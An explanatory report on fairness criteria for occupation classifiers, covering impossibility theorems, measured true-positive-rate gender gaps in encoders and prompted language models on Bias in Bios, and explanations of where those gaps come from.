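In the nurse example, suppose the developer keeps the TPR at 80% and wants the label to be as precise for men as for women. With 40 correct labels for men, the classifier can then make only 2.5 wrong ones, an FPR of about 0.26%. Women who are not nurses would get the label 19 times as often as men who are not nurses. Lowering women's precision to the men's level would be unreasonable, because the classifier would have to label 95% of the women who are not nurses as nurses.

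### Calibrated probabilities

The conflict also affects classifiers that give probabilities. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. Applied to nurses, they are:

- The probabilities are calibrated within each gender.
- Female and male nurses get the same average probability of being a nurse.
- Women and men who are not nurses get the same average probability of being one.

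"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three criteria can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The criteria are calibration within each group, equal average predicted probabilities across groups for people in the occupation, and equal average predicted probabilities across groups for people outside it. The theorem covers any way of producing the probabilities, including human judgement and classifiers that use gender.

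The proof is short. Let y be the average probability for nurses and x the average for everyone else. Calibration means that the probabilities in a group add up to the number of nurses in it, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

For women this gives x = 1 − y, and for men x = (1 − y) / 19. If x and y are the same for both genders, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

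A developer can still satisfy calibration and one of the other conditions. For example, if nurses of both genders receive an average score of 80%, women who are not nurses average 20% and men who are not nurses average about 1%.

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions together, but don't guarantee it. A developer could satisfy them by giving everyone the base rate as their probability, but these identical scores wouldn't help a recruiter distinguish between candidates. In Hedden's coin example, the base rates were equal and the algorithm was calibrated, yet the true-positive rates differed.

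The theorem is about average probabilities, but a recruiter may only care who is above a cut-off. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) works out which yes/no labels can come from applying a single cut-off to calibrated probabilities. In each group, precision must be at least the cut-off, and among people labelled "no", the share who hold the occupation must be below the cut-off.

The nurse classifier passes this test at a cut-off of 40%. The developer can attach these probabilities to its labels:

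| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| With the label "nurse" | 94.1% | 45.7% |
| Without it | 17.4% | 1.1% |

These probabilities are calibrated for both genders, and the same cut-off gives each gender a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. So the probabilities can satisfy calibration while the labels satisfy equalized odds. The theorem still holds because the probabilities average 79% for female nurses and 37% for male nurses. At a cut-off of 50%, the labels would no longer satisfy equalized odds, because no man would get the label.

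### What demographic parity would demand

The nurse classifier predicts "nurse" for 42.5% of women and 8.75% of men. If the developer raises the men's rate to match the women's, the classifier must label 425 of the 1,000 men as nurses, though only 50 are. If it still correctly identifies 40 of those 50, it mislabels 385 other men, so men's false-positive rate is 40.5% and their precision is 9.4%. If the developer instead lowers the women's rate to 8.75%, the classifier can identify at most 17.5% of the female nurses.

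The general conflict between parity and equalized odds follows from rearranging the earlier formula for the predicted share:

predicted share = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

If both genders have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their predicted shares is

(women's base rate − men's base rate) × (TPR − FPR)

In the example this is 45% × 75%, or 33.75 points. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, nurses get the label no more often than anyone else, so the label carries no information. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) reaches the same result for two classes.

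Parity in average probabilities also conflicts with calibration. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, calibrated probabilities average to each group's base rate, which here is 50% for women and 5% for men.

### Which pairs are compatible

Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, checked seven common criteria for classifiers with two classes and found that any two can be satisfied together. They also found five sets of three that can be satisfied together, but no sets of four. They count a combination as possible only if it leaves the classifier some freedom over a range of unequal base rates.

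The table applies this to the four rates in the nurse example. Each "yes" row gives one way of meeting the pair.

| Equal for women and men | Possible? | In the nurse example |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR (equalized odds) | Yes | Precision is 94.1% for women and 45.7% for men |
| TPR and precision | Yes | FPR is 5% for women and 0.26% for men |
| TPR and predicted share | Yes | FPR is 5% for women and 40.5% for men |
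| FPR and precision | Yes | TPR is 5% for women and 95% for men |
| FPR and predicted share | Yes | TPR is 12.5% for women and 80% for men |
| Precision and predicted share | Yes | TPR is 8% for women and 80% for men |
| TPR, FPR and precision | No | Exceptions: no false positives, or no true positives |
| TPR, FPR and predicted share | No | Exception: labels that carry no information |
| TPR, precision and predicted share | No | Exception: no true positives |
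| FPR, precision and predicted share | No | Exception: no false positives |

Equal opportunity can hold together with either equal precision or demographic parity, as long as false-positive rates are allowed to differ between groups. Equalized odds can't be combined with either.

A classifier that satisfies two criteria together may still be undesirable, for example if it finds 5% of female nurses and 95% of male ones. Equal TPR and equal precision look like a much better pair, but satisfying both requires the classifier to find 80% of male nurses while mislabelling only one in 380 other men as nurses. This is arithmetically possible, but the biographies may not contain enough information to achieve it.

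### What changes with 28 occupations

With a longer list of occupations, the developer can't adjust the FPR for nurses without affecting the results for other occupations. The 385 men whom the classifier mislabels as nurses to achieve parity also count as misses in their own occupations. At most 59.5% of the men outside nursing can then get the right label, compared with 95% of the women. Equal opportunity holds for nurses but is likely to fail for other occupations.

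Suppose the developer requires the same TPR, T, for both genders in every occupation, and parity for nurses. The classifier must label at least 500 × T women as nurses. It can label at most 50 × T + 950 × (1 − T) men as nurses, even if it labels every misclassified man from another occupation as a nurse. Parity therefore requires T to be at most 67.9%. The classifier can satisfy both equal opportunity and parity only if it is fairly inaccurate.

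A longer list also creates exceptions to the theorems. Take these 100 women and 100 men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 45 | 15 |
| Physicians | 15 | 5 |
| Teachers | 40 | 80 |

A classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity even when base rates differ between women and men. For example, a crude classifier might label everyone in healthcare a nurse and label every teacher correctly. It treats women and men in each occupation identically, so it satisfies equalized odds. If the label "nurse" is correct for 75% of the women who get it and 75% of the men, the classifier also satisfies predictive parity, even though it never identifies a physician.

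This doesn't contradict Chouldechova's result, which assumes equal false-positive rates when nurses are classified against everyone else. Here that rate is 27.3% for women and 5.9% for men, because physicians make up a larger share of women outside nursing than of men outside nursing. Benger and Ligett give a similar example with eight classes in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*.

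Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, describe when such exceptions occur. They require equalized odds and also that a decision-maker, such as a recruiter, who sees both the label and the person's gender has nothing to gain from treating women and men with the same label differently. Both conditions can hold only if the occupations split into blocks, where a person's block can always be determined from the classifier's input and the women and men within each block are spread over its occupations in the same proportions. In the example, healthcare is one block, and nurses make up three quarters of both the women and the men in it.

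In real healthcare biographies, nurses make up a far larger share of the women than of the men, so nurses and physicians can't share a block. A classifier would have to tell them apart without error.

Morgan and Pass also prove an approximate version, but it weakens as the number of classes grows. If both conditions hold to within about 1%, the proportions inside a block must be nearly equal with two classes, but can differ by a factor of almost three with 28.

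Parity and equalized odds can also coexist with a longer list of occupations. Suppose 30% of women are nurses and 10% are surgeons, the shares are reversed for men, and everyone else is a teacher. A classifier that recognises all teachers and flips a coin between "nurse" and "surgeon" for the rest satisfies both criteria. It does so by ignoring the difference between nurses and surgeons, which is where women and men differ and what a hospital recruiter needs to know.

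### Is approximate equality enough?

No real audit finds exactly equal rates, so an auditor has to accept some difference. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their theorem survives this in a weaker form. If their three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people who hold the occupation get an average probability of at least 1 − f(ε), where

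f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

A tolerance of 1% gives an f of 10.5%, and a tolerance of 5% gives 31.8%. In the nurse example, where the base rates differ by 45 points, the theorem still requires an average score of at least 68% for nurses at a 5% tolerance. But across all of Bias in Bios, the base rates for nurses differ by only 8.6 points, so the theorem imposes no such requirement even at a 1% tolerance.

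In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the impossibility results matter less in practice than people assume. They counted the combinations of FPR, TPR and precision that two groups could have, using whole percentages. Allowing the groups to differ by up to 10 points on each metric, rather than not at all, raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. They conclude that a 5-point margin is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20. They found more workable combinations when precision was high and when both base rates were close to 50%.

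They then tested 32 pairings of an outcome with a grouping such as sex or race, from five datasets on exams, loans, diabetes and American households. For each pairing, they checked whether a list of people of some length could approximately meet all three criteria with a precision of at most 70%. This was possible for 29 of the 32 pairings, including commuting times by race, where the groups' base rates ranged from 48.5% to 69.2%. It was not possible at any length for a Ukrainian language exam, where the base rates were 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students.

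Most occupations are more like the language exam. In Bias in Bios, for example, surgeons are 1.1% of the women and 5.3% of the men. The lists in the experiment were also chosen using the true outcomes. The experiment shows that acceptable lists exist, but a classifier has to find one from the text alone, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to do that.

A margin in percentage points is also very lenient for small rates. The version of the nurse classifier with equal TPR and equal precision has FPRs of 5% and 0.26%. These differ by less than 5 points, so it passes on all three criteria despite the 45-point difference in base rates. But women outside nursing still get the wrong label 19 times as often as men do. If precision were only 70%, the FPRs would be 34.3% and 1.8%, and the classifier would fail. (An FPR of 0.26% also falls between the whole percentages that Bell and colleagues counted,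 so their count may understate what is possible at low base rates.)

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) finds that calibration and error-rate constraints conflict in most cases, even when equalized odds is relaxed to the much weaker requirement that a weighted sum of the error rates be equal across groups.

A developer can also look for the best compromise instead of setting a margin for each rate. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built a method that adjusts a classifier's outputs to reduce violations of parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Benger and Ligett proved that the trade-off between equalized odds and equal reliability is a smooth curve if gender adds no information about occupation beyond what the text contains. The curve is steepest near perfect reliability, so giving up a little reliability there may bring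 error rates much closer together.

Benger and Ligett show that if a developer removes enough gender cues that the remaining text carries less information about gender than the occupation does, no classifier that uses only that text can be equally reliable for women and men.

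## How large the true-positive-rate gaps of language models are

Published TPR gaps for language models range from under 2 percentage points to more than 28. Much of this variation arises because researchers gave the models different numbers of occupations to choose from and summarised the results differently. Most figures are therefore comparable only with others from the same study.

### Fine-tuned encoders

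After the word-counting and recurrent classifiers of 2019, researchers turned to BERT and RoBERTa. These are encoders, language models that turn a text into embeddings instead of generating new text. Both are tiny by current standards, with BERT-base having about 110 million parameters.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, fine-tuned BERT-base on biographies from all 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. They divided women's TPR by men's instead of subtracting, so a result below 1 means the classifier misses women more often. A ratio can't be converted into a gap unless at least one of the TPRs is known. For example, a ratio of 0.77 could come from TPRs of 54.5% and 71%, as for surgeons in 2019, or from 23% and 30%, where the gap is 7 points.

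*Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) kept BERT-base unchanged and trained a classifier on its embeddings. One version first removed gender information from the embeddings, using Ravfogel and colleagues' method. This version labelled 79.5% of people correctly and still had a combined gap of 13.5 points across the 28 occupations.

### Prompted models from 2022 and 2023

Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, compared twelve prompted models with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The models chose among eight occupations: attorney, dentist, journalist, photographer, physician, professor, psychologist and teacher. The test set had 500 women and 500 men in each occupation. They ran each prompted model without examples, then with ten labelled biographies in the prompt (few-shot classification).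 A model could write up to five tokens, and its answer counted as correct if it contained the right occupation.

The eight occupations are those with more than 1,000 women and more than 1,000 men in the original test set. This rule leaves out surgeons, nurses, dietitians and pastors. One gender is scarce in each of those occupations, so their gaps would be larger if the pattern from 2019 held.

Aguirre and colleagues report 1 minus the absolute gap, so 87.4 means a gap of 12.6 points but doesn't show which gender has the higher rate. They don't explain how they got one figure from eight occupations' gaps. Each figure probably describes a single occupation, which the paper doesn't name. All 72 results for the prompted models are multiples of 0.2 points, the smallest possible step for one occupation with 500 people of each gender. An average over eight occupations would have finer steps. The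 figure also doesn't seem to be the largest of the eight gaps, because Llama-2-13B-chat has a gap of only 1.6 points, and chance alone would usually produce a larger one in at least one occupation.

Some of the smallest gaps come from models that could barely do the task. Without examples, LLaMA-13B had a gap of 0.2 points but a macro F1 of 11.5, slightly below random guessing. (F1 combines precision and TPR for one occupation, and macro F1 averages it over all of them.) With ten randomly chosen examples, its macro F1 rose to 74.2 and its gap to 18.0 points. Averaged over the twelve models, adding the examples raised macro F1 from 38.8 to 66.0 and the gap from 5.2 to 11.8 points. But examples don't necessarily make a competent model less fair. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was 12.6 points without examples and between 7.6 and 11.8 with them, depending on how the researchers chose them.

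### Llama 3.1 and 3.2

For prompted models, the most recent figures that use a standard summary of TPR gaps come from *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*. The paper tested Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 on a reduced version of Bias in Bios, before and after attempts to remove their bias. The unmodified Llama 3.1 classified 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men correctly. For Llama 3.2, the figures were 74.8% and 68.7%.

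These differences favour women, but they aren't TPR gaps. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of nurses and 60% of surgeons, whatever their gender. It will be more accurate for women than for men because a larger share of the women are nurses.

The root-mean-square (RMS) gap in true-positive rate between women and men across occupations was 28.5 points for Llama 3.1 and 25.6 for Llama 3.2. An RMS can't exceed the largest absolute value in it, so Llama 3.1 must have a gap of at least 28.5 points in some occupation. With 28 occupations, the RMS can be 1 to 5.3 times the mean absolute gap, so the mean for Llama 3.1 could be from 5.4 to 28.5 points.

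Some of the 28.5 points may be noise, because the RMS counts chance differences as gaps. If an occupation has 20 women and 20 men and the true TPR is 70% for both, the measured gap will typically be about 14 points in either direction. Even if every occupation were that small, the true gaps would still have an RMS of about 24.5 points, because the squares of the true gaps and the noise add up to the square of the measured figure. The paper doesn't give the number of biographies alongside its results, so the amount of noise is unclear.

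### The figures side by side

The table includes only models with no attempt to reduce bias. Neither study reports with its results whether names and pronouns were left in the biographies.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Occupations offered | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aguirre and colleagues** | | | **Macro F1** | **Absolute gap, probably in one occupation** |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | n/a | 8 | 79.6 | 8.8 |
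| text-davinci-003 | 0 | 8 | 82.8 | 20.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 10 | 8 | 80.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 8 | 84.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 | 8 | 84.6 | 11.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0 | 8 | 86.7 | 7.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | 10 | 8 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0 | 8 | 65.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 10 | 8 | 84.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0 | 8 | 69.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 10 | 8 | 73.9 | 5.4 |
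| ***Bi-directional Bias Attribution*** | | | **Accuracy** | **RMS gap over all occupations** |
| Llama 3.1 | not given | not given | 72.4% | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | not given | not given | 71.5% | 25.6 |

The ten examples are chosen at random. In the first study, chance can shift each gap by about 5 points in either direction, so the fine-tuned RoBERTa can't be ranked against GPT-3.5-turbo or Flan-UL2 prompted without examples. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, has a clearly larger gap than RoBERTa.

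The Llama 3.1 figure is calculated from squared gaps across every occupation in the test, probably including those with very few women or men. The GPT-3.5-turbo figure seems to cover one fairly balanced occupation, so we can't conclude from the two figures that Llama 3.1 has twice the gap.

### Results that don't fit in the table

Other studies use easier tasks. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B write out their reasoning before choosing among four occupations. It shows the size of the absolute TPR gap only in charts. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* offers two occupations at a time.

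A shorter list of occupations can hide a gap. Suppose a classifier mistakes surgeons for physicians more often when they are women. If the only alternative to "surgeon" is "teacher", it may label every surgeon correctly, which would remove the gap. High accuracy also limits the gap, since if women and men in an occupation both have TPRs above 95%, the gap must be below 5 points.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* also defines its combined gap as the average of the squared gaps, without mentioning a square root. If every occupation had a gap of 10 points, or 0.10, that average would be 0.01 and the RMS would be 0.10, so a reader who confused the two would be off by a factor of ten.

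In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) tested a newer commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini. Their prompt included a few example biographies and asked for an occupation and a confidence score from 0 to 100. They calculated the AUC for one occupation against all the others, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the occupation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The AUC differed between women and men by about 0.02 to 0.045.

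A gap in AUC may be much smaller than the gap in TPR. Suppose the model scores every woman, surgeon or not, 10 points lower for "surgeon" than a man with an equivalent biography. Female surgeons still outrank other women as often as they would without the penalty, so the AUC among women doesn't change. But a recruiter who contacts everyone with a score above 50 will miss more of the female surgeons.

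Xian and colleagues included GPT-4o in their tests but measured equalized odds instead of TPR gaps. The two audits of October 2026, one by Biswas and colleagues and the other by Kher and colleagues, measured predicted shares.

### Coding German survey answers

The German study by Kononykhina and colleagues is closer to the work of a statistical office. Its 39 pairs of masculine and feminine job titles came from a 2019 telephone survey of 1,415 adults. Professional coders had sorted the answers into the 1,286 categories of the official classification, and the researchers kept only the first occurrence of each title.

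The five embedding models compared each title with the official text for every category and listed the codes of the five most similar categories. The researchers repeated this with seven versions of the official text, which contained job descriptions, typical tasks, example titles or combinations of these. The "GPT" model is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, not a chatbot.

| Embedding model | Pairs with different top-five lists | Correct code in the list, on average | Feminine minus masculine titles |
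|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 56–77% | 62% | Up to +18 points; positive for five of seven texts |
| IBM | 64–77% | 51% | Mostly balanced, but −15 points for one text |
| Gemini | 59–82% | about 50% | Under 10 points, in both directions |
| Alibaba | 54–77% | about 50% | Under 10 points, in both directions |
| MiniLM | 54–72% | about 50% | Under 10 points, in both directions |

The ranges in the second column cover the seven versions of the official text. Longer texts didn't reliably make the lists more alike.

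Two lists count as different if even one code differs, so the overall 54% to 82% doesn't mean that most people would get the wrong code. For example, "Autor" and "Autorin" (author) shared their first suggestion, but three of the other four differed. The masculine form led to composer and publishing manager, and the feminine form to editor and notary.

The last column is the closest to a TPR gap, because it compares how often the correct code is found. GPT's largest difference came from 28 correct feminine titles and 21 correct masculine ones. It is weak evidence that the model favours women, because with so few titles its standard error is about 11 points, and it is the largest of 35 comparisons. The difference could also arise because the correct code for each form came from a different respondent. For example, if a male and a female teacher teach at different kinds of school, the same list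 of suggestions could be right for one and wrong for the other.

The study shows that a word ending can change the options a coder sees. But a human or a second program still has to choose from the list, and the study's accuracy and gaps are not comparable with those for biographies.

### Whether gaps still follow women's share

For fine-tuned encoders, Baksi and colleagues ran a regression across occupations to explain the ratio of women's TPR to men's. Women's share of the occupation in the fine-tuning data explained the ratio better than the associations between pronouns and jobs that BERT had learned before fine-tuning. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found a link between gender balance and errors in 2019, and removing pronouns did not eliminate it.

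The evidence for prompted models is thinner. The best comes from the name-swapping experiment by An and colleagues, where the effect of names followed women's share of the occupation fairly clearly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but only weakly in OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini.

This experiment isolates the effect of names, so it doesn't measure the gap between actual biographies of women and men, which may also differ in content. The RMS figures for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 do reflect content, but they don't show which gender each gap favours.

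### Larger and newer models

There is no good evidence that gaps shrink as models grow. Aguirre and colleagues tested four pairs of models that differ mainly in size, each without examples and with five ways of choosing the ten examples. The results are mixed:

- LLaMA-65B had a smaller gap than LLaMA-13B in four of the five few-shot settings. Without examples, neither model could do the task.
- Llama-2-70B had a smaller gap than Llama-2-13B in all five few-shot settings, but its F1 was also 13 to 33 points lower. Without examples, neither could do the task.
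- Alpaca-13B had a smaller gap than Alpaca-7B in all five few-shot settings, but its F1 never exceeded 34.0, compared with at least 76.1 for the smaller model. Its small gaps mostly reflect poor performance.
- Llama-2-70B-chat had a larger gap than Llama-2-13B-chat in four of the five settings where both could do the task. In the sixth, the 70B model's F1 fell to 1.0.

There is slightly better evidence that newer models have smaller gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo had a smaller gap than the older text-davinci-003 in all six settings (7.6 to 12.6 points, compared with 14.4 to 22.2). But this compares only two models from one company, probably on a single occupation. Llama 3.2 had a slightly smaller RMS gap than Llama 3.1, but it was also slightly less accurate, and a difference of 3 points could easily be noise if the test set was small.

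A proper test would run several sizes and generations of one model family on the same 28 occupations and report every gap along with the accuracy.

### The worst occupations

Surgeons stand out in the 2019 results because the bag-of-words classifier recognised female surgeons 16.5 points less often than male surgeons. The published summaries for prompted models don't support ranking occupations by gap, because Aguirre and colleagues left out the most unbalanced occupations and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* combines all of its gaps into one number.

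In the name experiment, among the occupations with published coefficients, the links between names and TPRs were strongest for nurses and pastors in Mistral-7B and for dietitians and nurses in Llama-3.1-8B. The link was weaker for surgeons in both models. These results are only a hint about the size of the gaps, because a strong link doesn't necessarily mean a large gap.

Any ranking of the gaps also has to account for the size of each occupation. The Bias in Bios test set has about 34 female rappers. If the true TPR were 70% for both genders, the gap for rappers would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with half a point for professors. Small occupations will therefore tend to appear in a list of the largest gaps even when the classifier's true TPR is the same for both genders.

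### The leading models of late 2026

None of these studies gives a TPR gap for the leading models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. For GPT-4.1-mini, there is only the AUC figure. Even the audits published in October 2026 used open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Gaps don't clearly rise or fall with a model's size or age, so the older figures are a poor guide to the gaps of the leading models.

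Auditors can measure the TPRs of closed models by querying them, but the main obstacle is the number of queries needed. Hartmann and colleagues reduced this number by training small models to imitate GPT-4.1-mini's scores, then querying GPT-4.1-mini on the biographies where the small models' scores differed most. They needed about 340 queries to estimate the AUC gap to within 0.02 on average, compared with 1,748 when they sampled biographies from each group at random.

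To measure the TPR gap in each of the 28 occupations to within about 5 points, an auditor needs roughly 500 women and 500 men per occupation, or 28,000 biographies in total. Running a model on that many short texts is practical, but Bias in Bios has too few people in its smallest occupations, with far fewer than 500 female rappers, for example.

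## Where the gaps come from

A classifier could miss more female surgeons than male ones for four main reasons. It may treat "she" or a woman's first name as evidence against "surgeon". It may do the same with other words that reveal gender, such as "husband". Female surgeons may more often do kinds of work that are harder to recognise as surgery. And the language model may have learned to associate surgery with men from the text it was pretrained on.

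These explanations overlap. A pronoun can affect a prediction only if the classifier has learned to connect it with occupations, either in pretraining or from labelled biographies. The exception is differences in the work, which can produce a gap even if the classifier has learned nothing about gender.

### Removing names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained each of their three classifiers twice, once on full biographies and once on scrubbed ones. Scrubbing left accuracy roughly the same and made the gaps in true-positive rate (TPR) smaller. Names and pronouns therefore caused part of the gaps while adding little to accuracy. But some occupations still had very large gaps, and the gaps still tended to follow women's share of the occupation:

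| Classifier | Correlation with women's share, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

With scrubbed text, a linear fit on women's share would account for 50% to 55% of the variation in the gaps, compared with 67% to 74% before scrubbing. The correlations don't show how much the gaps shrank.

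Accuracy hardly changed, even though a pronoun carries information about occupation. That information matters only when the rest of the biography is ambiguous, and other words may supply much of it anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender.

### Words that stand in for gender

Suppose that women and men in the same occupation wrote the same kinds of biographies, apart from names and pronouns. Writing x for a scrubbed biography, this means

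P(x | woman, occupation y) = P(x | man, occupation y)

Any classifier that used only x would then have equal true-positive rates, and someone who knew a person's occupation could not use x to guess their gender better than chance.

De-Arteaga and colleagues checked the second prediction by sampling 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of the 21 occupations that had at least that many of both in the training set. In this sample of 42,000 biographies, occupation gives no clue to gender. A bag-of-words classifier still identified gender from the scrubbed text 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are a minimum for the gender information left in the text, since a better classifier might find more. So many words correlate with gender that the researchers considered it infeasible to delete them all.

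The researchers then looked for the words that mattered most in the gender classifier. For each word, they added up the attention weights, which are the weights that the neural network learns to give to words. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently ranked near the top in repeated runs.

The occupation classifier gave more attention to the word "women" in every occupation when the biographies had no pronouns than when they did. Attention to "husband" and "wife" showed a similar but smaller change. This suggests that the classifier used such words as substitutes for the missing pronouns.

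The network trained on scrubbed text also gave "she" a lot of attention when the researchers put pronouns back into the test biographies, although the word was not in its training biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on web text and already linked "she" to related words. A developer who trains a classifier on scrubbed biographies should therefore also scrub the texts it later classifies.

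Attention to a word doesn't prove that the word changes the label. The network also attended to "women" in occupations with little or no TPR gap. Baksi and colleagues ran a more direct test with BERT by deleting the words. They picked the 75 words in the biographies whose embeddings were closest to "he" and "she", deleted them along with the pronouns, and fine-tuned the model again. The gap between women's and men's TPRs shrank in every occupation. They got a very similar reduction when they chose the words with a different measure of how gendered a word is. This is fairly strong evidence that proxy words cause part of the gap left after scrubbing.

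Xian and colleagues measured how much gender information a prompted model's predictions contain by trying to infer each person's gender from only the log probabilities that the model gave to the 28 occupations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of women and men identified correctly, was 87.7%. Balanced accuracy rose to 99.6% when they also asked the model about gender.

Some of this is unavoidable, because women and men hold different jobs. The best balanced accuracy that anyone could get from a person's true occupation alone is

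½ × (1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between women's and men's true occupations. At 23.1%, this gives about 62%. The model's probabilities therefore reveal much more about gender than the occupations themselves do.

However, the texts in this test may contain pronouns, so the result doesn't show that proxy words are responsible. It also doesn't imply a large TPR gap. If "she" raised the probability of "nurse" from 0.1% to 0.3% in a lawyer's biography, that shift would help reveal her gender without changing her predicted label.

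### Differences in the work itself

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences that remain after scrubbing. Women and men may present themselves differently, or they may specialise in different parts of an occupation.

Some outside evidence suggests that women and men present themselves differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Altenburger and colleagues of recent business-school graduates' LinkedIn profiles. The women were more modest about their accomplishments than the men and less likely to fill in free-form fields. A classifier has less information to use when a profile leaves things out.

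Specialisation could create a gap without any gender cue. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of heart surgeons but only 50% of eye surgeons, because it often labels eye surgeons as physicians. It does this equally for women and men:

| | Female surgeons | Male surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgeons | 40 | 70 |
| Eye surgeons | 60 | 30 |
| Surgeons the classifier finds | 36 + 30 = 66 | 63 + 15 = 78 |

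The true-positive rate gap is −12 points overall but zero within each speciality. Deleting every gendered word would not change it. To close the gap, the developer would have to train the classifier to recognise eye surgeons.

An auditor could test this explanation by comparing TPRs within specialities, but Bias in Bios has labels only for the 28 broad occupations. Deleting proxy words doesn't settle the question either, because some of them also describe the work. In a surgeon's biography, "women" may refer to her patients, whereas "husband" refers to her family. If deleting "women" reduces a gap, the classifier might have been using the word as a clue to her gender, her speciality or both.

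Specialisation can't explain all of the gaps. An and colleagues kept the described work the same by putting hundreds of names into the same biographies, but for several occupations the true-positive rates still depended on how feminine the name was.

### Gender inside the model

An and colleagues also looked for the source of this effect in the embeddings of their four models. They took nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and averaged each word's embedding over 6,000 contexts based on Wikipedia sentences. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the two words in a pair differ most. They scored each name by the dot product of its embedding with this "gender direction". A higher score means the model represents the name as more feminine.

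To check the scores, the researchers used them to predict whether a name usually belongs to women or men. A logistic regression on the score alone was right 68% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 66% to 77% for the full embeddings, which contain thousands of numbers.

The scores also depend on context. A name's score generally became more feminine after a prompt described the person as having a mostly female occupation, such as nurse, and more masculine after a mostly male one. Scores for names that both women and men use shifted more than those for strongly gendered names. So the association between gender and occupation works in both directions.

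For each occupation, An and colleagues then calculated an "internal coefficient". This is the rank correlation, across the 470 names, between a name's gender score and the average probability the model gives to the correct occupation. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, names with more masculine scores raised the probability of "pastor" and lowered that of "dietitian".

Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the internal coefficients and the bias coefficients, which measure how true-positive rates vary with the femininity of a name, was 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. Some agreement is built in because both coefficients depend on the probability the model gives to the correct occupation, so it is notable that the correlations aren't higher.

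The internal measure missed the effect of names for nurses and journalists, and indicated one for physicians and accountants where the TPRs showed none. The effect for nurses was among the strongest in both models, so an auditor who relied on the internal measure could overlook an important case. The correlation also doesn't show that the gender direction causes the gaps. To test that, researchers would have to change the embeddings along that direction and see whether the predictions changed.

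### Pretraining or fine-tuning data?

Developers who fine-tune a model inherit any gaps that come from pretraining, but if the gaps come from the labelled biographies, they can look for the problem in their own data. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested where the gaps come from, using RoBERTa and scrubbed biographies.

Before fine-tuning, they measured the model's associations between occupations and pronouns with sentences such as "She is a nurse" and "He applied for the position of surgeon". An occupation's score is the difference between the two pronouns' log probabilities, adjusted for how likely each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden. After fine-tuning, they measured the ratio of women's TPR to men's.

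They then altered the model before fine-tuning and checked whether the ratios changed:

- They replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, so that the classifier learned only from the biographies. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the disparities hardly changed. Their correlation with those of the normal model was 0.93.
- They added random noise to the model's word embeddings. This also had little effect on the disparities.
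- They used a debiasing method that reduced the pronoun scores. At every strength they tried, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

The result with random weights is the most informative because it shows that a classifier can develop these gaps without any pretraining. The surgeon ratio is also the same as for the 2019 bag-of-words classifier (71% compared with 54.5%), which had no pretraining either, although it used full biographies.

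Steed and colleagues next used a regression to compare the two explanations across occupations and altered models:

log(women's TPR / men's TPR) = b₀ + b₁ × pronoun score + b₂ × women's share + adjustments

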